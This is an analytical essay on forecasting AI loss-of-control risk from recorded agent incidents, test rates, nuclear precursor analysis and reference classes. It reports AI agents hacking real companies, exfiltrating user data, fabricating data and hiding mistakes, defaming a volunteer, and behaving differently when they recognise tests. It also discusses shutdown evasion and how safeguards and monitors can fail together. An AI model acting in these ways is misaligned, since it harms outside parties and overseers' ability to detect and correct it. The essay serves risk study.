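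OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations, and in September Anthropic added a fourth. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

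One model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. A third broke into a company's systems but stopped when it realised they were real. The fourth attacked outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the targets were real. It found no sign that they had pursued their own goals or tried to hide what they did.

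### One event or 700?

Both companies' incidents can be counted in more than one way. Anthropic's can be counted as four incidents or seven runs, because four runs of one exercise involved attacks on the same company.

| What counts as one event | OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|
| An incident | 1 | 4 |
| An agent run that took part | About 700 | 7 |

Anthropic has four times as many events as OpenAI if each incident counts as one event, but OpenAI has 100 times as many as Anthropic if each run does. Neither ratio is a fair comparison of the two companies' models, because the tests and the number of opportunities for such events were different.

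The choice of what to count has just as large an effect on a forecast. Suppose OpenAI launched 30,000 agents. Counting the attack as one event gives a rate of 1 in 30,000 runs, while counting each participant gives 1 in 43. If the runs were independent, the first rate would imply a 63% chance of at least one break-in during another test of the same size, usually by one or two agents. The second would imply about 700 break-ins, almost always within 50 of that number. Neither rate adequately describes a process that can produce no break-ins for a long time and then hundreds at once.

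The agents did not act independently of one another. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that one agent devised a way to get data out of Hugging Face, and hundreds were using it within hours. Like aftershocks, most of the 700 cases happened because of earlier ones. A forecaster should therefore record them as one event of size 700, and estimate separately how often such attacks start and how large they become.

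With one attack on record, the 95% interval for the expected number of attacks over the same exposure is 0.025 to 5.6. Treating the attack's 700 participants as independent events would give an interval of about 650 to 750, which is far too precise.

The 700 participants are still useful for estimating how readily agents join an attack that is already under way. They were about 58% of the agents that used the message board during the period METR studied, but METR found that the vast majority of the agents active when the attack began took part. A forecaster could apply that share to other agents only if they were similar models in a similar situation.

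Separate incidents can also have a common cause. One outside partner, Irregular, built the exercises in all four of Anthropic's cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular also found a case in which OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website. If the companies have now fixed that mistake, a yearly rate that includes all five incidents will be too high for next year.

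### Disclosures and wider searches

OpenAI disclosed many more incidents in September. On September 5 it acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites, after researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), so anyone who checked could see that the activity was abnormal. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

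On September 16 OpenAI published a framework for reporting such behaviour and disclosed six more incidents. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that all six occurred in the previous six months, in systems still under development. Agents had made up data, hidden mistakes and moved files onto the public internet without permission. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that on September 25 OpenAI disclosed dozens of cases in which agents had sent internal data to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded.

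The next day, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes from both tests and real use. The episodes included failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a sharp jump in September, although many of those incidents had happened months earlier. Anthropic's fourth incident, for example, happened in January. A forecaster looking for a trend has to arrange incidents by the date they happened and allow for recent ones that nobody has found yet.

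A company can also raise the count just by searching more of its records. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a company that checks 1,000 runs will find about 10 cases, and one that checks 2 million will find about 20,000, even though the model behaves the same way. Mills gives the example of Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs on tasks it could complete only by escaping. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a rate this low could produce a large count.

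A wider search doesn't always find more incidents. Anthropic found its first three, which involved six runs, by searching 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of records containing the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including ordinary training runs, and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

The larger set of runs is reassuring about what the records contain, but using it greatly lowers the apparent rate, from 1 in 23,500 (six runs out of 141,006) to 1 in 69 million (seven out of 481 million). The first figure is closer to a useful rate because Anthropic had selected those runs for possible internet access. Most of the 481 million probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so including them understates how often it attacks when it can.

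Searches can also miss the most worrying cases. Anthropic tested new software that reviews records for reckless behaviour, but it did not flag the run that produced the malicious package, because the model's reasoning led the software to treat the targets as simulated. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities. If that continues, companies could find a smaller share of incidents as their models become more capable.

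### Tests with a known number of runs

Researchers who run their own tests know how many opportunities an agent had to act without authorisation, so they can calculate a rate. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* reports that the AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 test runs of the two companies' models. At most 16% of runs contained such an action, since a single run could contain several. Running more tests would not by itself raise a rate like this, because the number of runs would grow along with the number of cases.

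Test rates don't carry over directly to ordinary use. The testers choose the scenarios, often to make misbehaviour likely, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. To forecast incidents in the real world, a forecaster needs two numbers:

expected incidents = number of risky situations × share in which the system misbehaves

Anthropic estimated the second number by recreating parts of its incidents in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of one exercise. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Models differ so much that AI agents have no single background rate. If everyone who used Mythos 5 switched to Opus 5, the rate for those users on this exercise would fall by more than half without either model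 changing.

Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply outside a simulation. But if they are even roughly right, the real incidents were rare mainly because the models seldom had the opportunity to cause them. In that case, more agents with internet access could mean more incidents, even if each new model behaves better than the last.

### The baseline these records support

The observatory's past counts can serve as a baseline for its next one. Since November 2025, the average for each period has been between 3.6 and 10 incidents a day, or roughly 110 to 310 a month. Another month in that range would be unremarkable. A month with 1,000 incidents would need an explanation, which could be worse behaviour, but could also be more use, more publicity or a change in how the observatory searches.

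Company disclosures are much less suitable for a baseline, because they depend on what each company searches and chooses to publish. They show that certain kinds of incident can happen and set a minimum for how many have. Controlled tests can be used to calculate rates, but only for a particular model in particular scenarios, and those rates go out of date when people start using a new model.

Better reporting would make the counts more complete. OpenAI's framework is voluntary, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like these. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal by a coalition of more than 120 organisations to require participating companies to disclose certain incidents and preserve detailed records. To calculate a rate,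 outsiders would also need to know how much the agents ran, how much of that time they had access to outside systems, and how much of the record the company had searched.

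## From recorded AI incidents to a catastrophe that has not happened

People who see the recorded incidents as warnings of a loss-of-control catastrophe usually rely on an argument with three premises:

1. Minor incidents are becoming more frequent for each hour that people use AI.
2. Minor incidents and a catastrophe have the same causes.
3. Nothing reliably stops a minor incident from growing into a catastrophe.

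If all three are true, the chance of a catastrophe is rising. To say how high it is, a forecaster also needs to know how often an incident would grow into one:

expected catastrophes = number of incidents × chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe

### Are incidents becoming more frequent?

The best evidence for the first premise comes from the posts on X that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected. Among posts that passed their first filter, the share containing credible evidence of scheming or related behaviour rose from 0.21% in the first month to 0.61% in the last. If people had only been complaining more, that share should have stayed about the same.

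It could also have risen because more people were using agents, which can do more than a chatbot and leave clearer evidence when they misbehave. Developers released about ten agentic models and tools during those five months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that measuring a tendency to scheme would require counting the interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not, which their method can't do. Newer Claude models were also less reckless than an older one when Anthropic recreated its break-ins.

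The first premise is therefore unproven, but the argument does not need it. Growing use can raise the number of incidents even if the rate per hour of use falls, and each incident is a chance for something worse to happen.

### Do minor incidents and catastrophes share causes?

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither fault is specific to hacking exercises. An agent that ignores a ban on deleting files might ignore a ban on something much more dangerous if it ran a power grid. Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that today's mostly minor harms are not a stable baseline, because the harm depends on what people entrust to agents as well as on how the agents behave.

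On the other hand, several of the most damaging incidents look like mistakes. Google's coding tool Antigravity misunderstood a request to clear a cache and deleted the contents of an entire drive. An agent managing a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for far less. Amazon's coding tool Kiro decided to delete and rebuild part of the company's cloud infrastructure, which caused a 13-hour outage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that misread instructions or a failure to foresee consequences may explain such cases better than scheming.

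More capable models should make fewer blunders. But a loss-of-control catastrophe would probably involve sustained resistance to human control, and greater capability would make that resistance more effective. The total number of incidents could therefore fall while incidents of deliberate resistance, which are more dangerous, become more common. For example, if blunders fell from 90 to 45 and deliberate incidents rose from 10 to 30, the total would fall from 100 to 75.

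The highest-scoring incident in the collection was closer to the dangerous kind. After a volunteer rejected an agent's contribution to Matplotlib, a widely used software library, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Its instructions did not explicitly call for this. The second premise is plausible for incidents like this, and a forecaster should count them separately from blunders.

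### Does anything stop them from growing?

So far, people have contained the incidents. Most of the harm was to code and data, which users could often restore from backups. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually. If so, incidents of intermediate severity should come first, and people should have time to respond to them.

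But agents are gaining access to systems that are harder to restore, and past containment may have depended on how little the agents could do. The third premise is a claim about a probability, which a forecaster could try to estimate by extrapolating from the severity of past incidents or by working out the chance that each remaining safeguard fails.

### Extrapolating from the incident scores

Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted incidents that a language model scored at 5 or more out of 9. A forecaster could try to extend these counts with the Gutenberg-Richter relation, in which each step up is rarer by the same factor. The last column shows how often an incident would score 9 if the ratio in that row applied to every higher score:

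| Score | Incidents in five months | Ratio to the number at the next score | Average interval between incidents that score 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 516 | 3.4 | 39 days |
| 6 | 152 | 5.2 | 5 months |
| 7 | 29 | 29 | 12 years |
| 8 | 1 | | |
| 9 | 0 | | |

The ratio is not constant, so the forecast for the next score ranges from 39 days to 12 years. The change is unlikely to be due to chance. The single ratio that best fits all the counts is about 4.3, which predicts seven incidents with a score of 8. If seven were expected, chance would produce one or none less than 1% of the time.

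Seismologists also use curves that bend, so a changing ratio would not by itself rule out extrapolation. The more basic problem is that the scores are ranks. A 7 is higher than a 6, but nobody has established by how much, so the spacing between scores is arbitrary. Relabelling 5, 6, 7 and 8 as 5, 5.6, 6.4 and 7.8 keeps every incident in the same order and makes the counts fit a Gutenberg-Richter line with a b-value of 1 almost perfectly. Since anyone can produce a straight line this way, even a good fit would not justify extending the line.

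The scores measure the strength and credibility of the evidence as well as the severity of the behaviour. A serious incident with a partial screenshot could score lower than a less serious one with a full transcript. Under its instructions, the model had to choose the lower score when in doubt, and a 9 "should be extremely rare". Some of the steep drop at the top therefore comes from the instructions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues intended the scores only as a guide to which incidents to investigate first.

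Other scales have similar limitations. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes warning levels from 0 to 5, where level 4 includes widespread incidents and measurable harm, and level 5 means that control has fundamentally broken down. Level 5 differs from level 4 in kind, and the scale doesn't measure how far apart they are. METR (2026) plots incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and one for how deceptive it was. This keeps the two qualities separate but still provides no unit for measuring an incident's size.

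### What could replace the scores

Money lost, hours of outage and the number of computers affected are real amounts, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues report the first two for a few cases. Someone would have to record the same measure for every incident above some minimum size.

Even then, the extrapolation would be very long, because a loss of $1 trillion is 3.7 million times the $270,000 that the cryptocurrency agent gave away. If losses follow a power law with an exponent of 1, the larger loss is 3.7 million times as rare, but with an exponent of 0.6 it is only about 8,700 times as rare. Choosing between those exponents would require data on a great many incidents, and a single curve may not fit the whole range.

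Financial loss also measures harm rather than loss of control. One agent can destroy a valuable database in a second and then stop, while another can resist shutdown for a week and do little damage. The time from the first attempt to stop a system until it stops is a closer measure of loss of control. Most records don't include this time, although companies could log it.

### Accident precursors at nuclear plants

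Nuclear regulators had a similar problem, because serious reactor accidents are rare but equipment failures are common. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979 in response to a 1978 recommendation. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates the program's start to the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

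The programme's analysts score each near miss by how likely it was to end in core damage, meaning severe damage to the reactor's fuel from inadequate cooling. NRC explains that they start with the failures that occurred and map them onto the accident sequences in a risk model of the plant. They then use the model to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. For an event such as a power cut, the result is the conditional probability of core damage. For a broken part that wasn't needed, the result is how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event or fault generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million.

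*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a typical year. Plants filed 165 event reports, and analysts examined 24 of them closely. Nine of those were precursors, and an inspection finding added a tenth. In one precursor, a Texas reactor lost its outside power supply, and the conditional probability of core damage was 4 in a million.

Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Their average risk was about 67 times that of the other 72. A count that gave every precursor the same weight would miss nearly all of this difference, and a monthly total of AI incidents has the same limitation because it weights every incident equally.

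Earlier records are similar. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that NRC evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005:

| Probability of core damage above | Number of events and conditions |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 262 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 237 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 166 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 |

These counts don't follow a constant ratio either, but that doesn't matter here. Each event's size is already a probability of core damage, the outcome regulators care about, so they can add the sizes without extrapolating. Counting each event at the lowest probability in its band gives a total of at least 0.36 expected core-damage accidents, of which the top three events contribute 0.3.

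### A worked chain for an AI agent

The same method could in principle apply to AI incidents. Consider an agent that breaks out of its test environment. Four more things have to go wrong before there is a catastrophe, and the probabilities here are invented:

| What has to go wrong | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Monitoring misses the break-out | 10% |
| Network controls fail to keep the agent off outside computers | 5% |
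| Operators fail to shut it down | 2% |
| The damage becomes catastrophic before anyone regains control | 10% |

Multiplying the four gives a conditional probability of 1 in 100,000. With 200 break-outs a year, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years.

This assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Now let a single cause defeat the first three together in 2% of break-outs. For example, everyone might wrongly believe that the agent has no internet access, so nobody monitors it, restricts it or prepares to stop it. In those cases only the last step remains, with its 10% chance. The overall probability becomes

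0.98 × 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002

or 1 in 500, which is 200 times as high. With 200 break-outs a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 33%.

Testing each safeguard separately would hardly reveal the danger, because the three failure rates would rise only from 10%, 5% and 2% to about 12%, 7% and 4%. Multiplying the new rates would give about 1 in 31,000, which is still 62 times too low.

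NRC analysts therefore search for "windowed events", in which several safety systems are out of action at the same time. In May 2024, an operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee closed the wrong valve and disabled one of two cooling systems while the other was down for planned maintenance. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and the event did not count as a precursor because both systems were out so briefly and the risk was so low.

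The break-ins by Anthropic's models also involved overlapping failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models were running without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests, when the misconfiguration put them online. One model's reasoning also misled the software that reviewed its records, so a fault in the model weakened a safeguard meant to catch that fault.

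### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

The NRC can calculate these probabilities because engineers know how a reactor's safety systems depend on one another and have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and generators fail. AI developers have no comparable knowledge or records. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

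Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues through a chain of claims, but states most of them in words rather than numbers. It calls severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These phrases could describe risks that differ by a factor of ten. If they mean a 1% chance of such misalignment and an 80% chance of mitigation, the remaining risk is 0.2%. If they mean 5% and 60%, it is 2%.

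Even with better records, past accidents could understate how often safeguards against AI would fail together. Whereas a pump's breakdown isn't timed to coincide with a generator's failure, an AI system that was deliberately evading control could wait until several safeguards were weak.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

The chain also needs an initial estimate of how often a system will attempt something dangerous. A developer may test a model on a thousand requests before release, and the public may then send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from small tests how a model will behave at that larger scale.

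Their method uses the fact that a language model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that produced a safe answer once might produce a dangerous one in 1 of 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this the request's elicitation probability, p, and forecast the largest value to expect among many more requests:

1. Estimate p for every test request, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer.
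2. Take the ten requests with the highest p and convert each value to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters. For 100,000 requests, this is the top 1 in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which also supplies the generalized Pareto distribution. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies ln p by the same factor. For example, if the worst request in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. It shrinks by another third at each further step, to about −2.7 for 10,000 requests and −1.8 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 requests would succeed about once in 60 attempts. A developer who tried each of the original 1,000 requests once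 would probably have seen none of them succeed.

Many small probabilities can also add up. The chance of at least one dangerous answer, if people send each request once, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 requests that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, this is 63%, although no single request is reliably dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000.

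The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. This made little practical difference because most of the probabilities were very small, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the requests instead of only the worst ten, was too low 72% of the time.

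Jones and colleagues also tested choices that are closer to loss of control. They used a model to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as to act as a business or medical assistant. Claude then answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The average error was 0.14 on questions where no test instructions had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. The researchers caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

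The method assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as real ones, but attackers adapt and people find new uses for a model. It also assumes that the straight line continues well beyond the data. The experiments extended it by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 requests to a billion takes six. The method covers only one model and one defined behaviour at a time. It could help estimate how often an agent will try to avoid shutdown, but not whether the attempt would succeed or how much harm would follow.

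### When a model suspects a test

Even a test made up of realistic requests can underestimate a model's rate of misbehaviour if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better as a result. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't correct this. If a model passes 3,000 tests without misbehaving, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on its rate of misbehaviour. But if it recognised 90% of them as tests, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the limit rises to 1 in 100. In practice, nobody knows that share precisely, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

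The bias can also go the other way. Some of the models in Anthropic's break-ins explained away signs that their targets were real, which may have made them more reckless. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found the same mistake in ordinary use, where Google's Gemini concluded that it was being tested and adjusted its answers. A test rate could therefore be too high for some behaviours and too low for others.

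Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This could weaken several parts of a safety argument at once, since the same tests may support both the claim that a model is well behaved and the claim that it lacks dangerous skills. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to real use as it happens. That would avoid most of the problem, but developers would learn about a dangerous behaviour only after release.

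### When safety depends on limited ability

A low rate of serious incidents can mean that AI systems rarely attempt anything dangerous, or that they try and fail. The difference matters because AI systems are quickly becoming more capable. If an agent tries to evade shutdown in 1 of every 1,000 runs and succeeds in 1 of every million attempts, there is one success per billion runs. If later models try just as often but succeed in 1 of every 100 attempts, there is one success per 100,000 runs, a 10,000-fold increase.

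In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their own review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

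That reason may not hold for long. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. If these doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach about 270 hours a year later. Anthropic also warns in its report that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

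Forecasters should therefore ask for records of failed attempts as well as successful ones. In the shutdown example, a million runs would contain about 1,000 attempts and almost certainly no successes. A record of successes alone would almost certainly be empty, just as it would be for a system that made no attempts.

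## How forecasters can combine background rates with other evidence

No reference class contains a loss-of-control catastrophe, so a forecaster who wants a starting rate must estimate one from other events. These include past wars and epidemics, earlier inventions, and animal extinctions that followed the arrival of humans. The resulting rates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and forecasters disagree about whether any of them is informative.

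### Choosing a reference class

A reference class works best when the process that produced the past events will also produce the next one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor rank forecasts by how closely they meet this condition. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to future ones. Car insurers have to decide which drivers count as similar, but the choice might change their estimates by only 20%. In 2015, a forecaster asking whether Greece would leave the euro could have counted failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions, with no clear reason to prefer one of them. They consider reference classes much less useful still for forecasting human extinction caused by AI.

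In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo would use "reference class" only for many cases that closely resemble the new one, and "analogy" for any weaker comparison. By that standard, comparing advanced AI to the arrival of humans is an analogy, since no other species has had a similar effect.

A reference class also has to include the cases in which nothing happened. A list of only the inventions that caused disasters would make inventions look more dangerous than they are. The forecaster should choose the class before calculating its rate, so that the result can't influence the choice. Vaccine investigators set their case definition before counting cases for the same reason.

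### Two sets of starting rates

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compiled the largest wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and cases of forced labour in history. Eleven of them since 1500 killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which implies about a 2% chance of such an event in any given year. Deadlier events were proportionally rarer, so he estimates a 0.2% chance per year of an event that kills 10% of the population.

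Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, asks a narrower question, which is how likely AI with superhuman general abilities is to cause human extinction. He gathers dozens of estimates into several classes and averages each class. Over fifty years, the two approaches give:

| Event | Reference class | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of people die within a decade, from any cause | Catastrophes since 1500 | 63% |
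| 10% of people die within a decade, from any cause | Catastrophes since 1500 | 10% |
| AI causes human extinction | Species that met a far more intelligent one | 6.7% |
| AI causes human extinction | Earlier threatening inventions | 3.9% |
| AI causes human extinction | Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% |
| AI causes human extinction | Harm from AI systems so far | 0.07% |
| AI causes human extinction | Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% |

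Much of the gap between the first and last rows arises because they cover different events. Extending Steinhardt's pattern to an event that kills everyone would give a probability of 0.02% a year, or 1% over fifty years, which is in the middle of Freitas-Groff's figures. But at that rate humans would have had almost no chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the pattern must stop holding somewhere short of extinction.

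Estimates also vary within a reference class. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest animals, died out after humans reached them. Freitas-Groff then asks how many other intelligent species to count, since none of them is known to have caused extinctions. Dividing 50% by the eight living great ape species gives 6.25%, and dividing it by 450 primate species gives 0.11%.

The estimate also depends on how forecasters count earlier inventions. Under the prior that Freitas-Groff uses, if n threatening inventions have not caused extinction, the next one has a 1/(2n + 2) chance of doing so. His results for this class range from 0.6%, which corresponds to about 81 separate inventions, to 6.3%, which corresponds to about 7 broad categories. Grouping the same inventions into categories therefore raises the estimated risk from the next one about tenfold.

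Freitas-Groff's estimates for takeover are much higher, with averages of 16 to 26%. They measure the share of humanity's resources that AI would control. A share of 20% could mean that AI is certain to control a fifth of those resources, or that it has a one in five chance of controlling all of them, and only the second would be a loss-of-control catastrophe. He describes the exercise as rough. In one class, the published geometric mean is larger than the published maximum, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

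### Do past rates apply to a new technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that animal extinctions, industrial revolutions and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that we can draw qualitative lessons from history, but argue that we can't get from it a probability that a government could use to justify a costly policy.

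Steinhardt answers this kind of objection by arguing that forecasters who start from a past rate have to say what is different now. A forecaster who expects a higher rate for AI has to name a property that past catastrophes had and earlier technologies lacked. Being new is not enough, because people have introduced many technologies and none has yet caused a catastrophe by his definition. Steinhardt names several properties that could qualify. AI can copy itself, as a virus does, and adapt quickly, and AI systems may coordinate and seek power, as armies and governments do.

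The Groningen gas field supports the sceptics, because centuries of seismic quiet before extraction gave no indication of what extraction would do. But rejecting reference classes doesn't justify a low estimate. Someone who expects AI to be about as safe as other software is also using a background rate. Aryeh Englander argues similarly, in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, that if the forecasts are unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either.

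Steinhardt's method makes disagreements more specific but doesn't settle them. His historical rate gives a 5% chance that some catastrophe will kill 10% of humanity within 25 years, and he expects AI to add another 10 percentage points, a figure based on his own judgement. The properties he lists, such as self-replication, also need background rates. He notes that most new predators and pathogens don't wipe out their prey or hosts, and computer worms have copied themselves for decades without killing 1% of humanity. To learn how much self-replication raises the risk, a forecaster would also have to count the replicators that didn't cause catastrophes.

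### Several models of the rate

Since no class is clearly right, a forecaster can keep several possible rates and give each a weight:

1. Define an event that somebody could check.
2. Choose the exposure.
3. Write down several models of the rate, each with a reason why it might be true.
4. Give each model a weight, meaning the probability that it is the correct one.
5. Update the weights as evidence arrives.
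6. Report the average together with the range of the models.

Suppose the event is that an AI agent keeps running for at least 24 hours after its operator first tries to stop it, and that an outside investigator confirms this. Agent-hours would be the best measure of exposure, but companies don't publish them, so the forecaster uses calendar years and notes how much growth in use each model assumes. The numbers here are invented:

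| Model | Yearly risk | Weight | Contribution to the forecast | Weight after one quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fail independently | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% | 52% |
| Some safeguards share a weakness | 2% | 35% | 0.70% | 36% |
| One flaw defeats most safeguards | 20% | 15% | 3.00% | 12% |

The contributions add up to 3.75%. After a year without the event, the forecaster multiplies each model's weight by the probability of such a year under that model (99.9%, 98% and 80%), then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. The forecast for the next year falls only to about 3.3%, because the chance of a year without the event was 80% even under the most pessimistic model.

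The worst model accounts for 80% of the original 3.75% forecast. Cutting its weight from 15% to 5% and giving the difference to the safest model lowers the forecast to 1.8%. Raising its weight to 30% increases the forecast to 6.7%. Making the safest model ten times safer lowers the forecast only to 3.70%. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend most of it deciding whether to give the worst model a weight of 5%, 15% or 30%.

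A good test can lower a forecast as much as many years without a catastrophe. Suppose a system would pass a test 10% of the time if the worst model were true and 90% of the time otherwise. A pass would lower the forecast to about 1.3%. Without the test, it would take almost ten years without a catastrophe to lower the forecast that far.

Those ten years would count as evidence only if the systems stayed the same. Suppose that after the first quiet year, developers release a new generation of agents, with a 5% chance that it introduces the flaw described in the worst model. The weight on that model rises to about 17%, and the forecast rises to 4.1%, which is higher than at the start.

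The average also gives the wrong answer over longer periods if the forecaster treats it as a constant rate. A constant 3.75% a year would mean a 32% chance of at least one event in ten years. Calculating the ten-year chance under each model and then averaging gives 20%. The first method doesn't account for the fact that several quiet years would make the model with the highest rate less likely.

### Where the weights come from

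Kokotajlo objects to blending several methods with weights chosen by intuition, and denies that forecasting tournaments support the practice. The objection matters in the example because the 15% was not based on data. If forecasters write down their weights, critics can at least see which number to dispute.

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published estimates for disasters that could end civilisation or humanity. They point out that starting assumptions matter little in most sciences, because evidence soon outweighs them, but matter a great deal for disasters with almost no evidence. Estimates can also differ widely even when researchers agree on a model. Two research groups estimated the chance that influenza experiments would cause a pandemic by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by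 the chance that it would spread, and their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

The choice of average can matter as much as the weights. If exactly one of the three models is true, the overall probability is the ordinary weighted average of their estimates. When forecasters combine people's opinions, they often use the geometric mean of the odds, which gives high estimates less influence. For the three models, it would give about 0.65% instead of 3.75%, mostly because it reduces the influence of the highest estimate. Freitas-Groff reports both averages across his extinction classes, with the ordinary average at about 4% and the geometric mean at about 0.03%.

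Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, used the geometric mean to combine six members' estimates of the chance that, within ten years, AI will kill more than a million people in a single year. The estimates were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Their geometric mean is about 10%, and their ordinary average is 17%. Samotsvety also published the individual estimates, so readers can see that only one member gave 10%.

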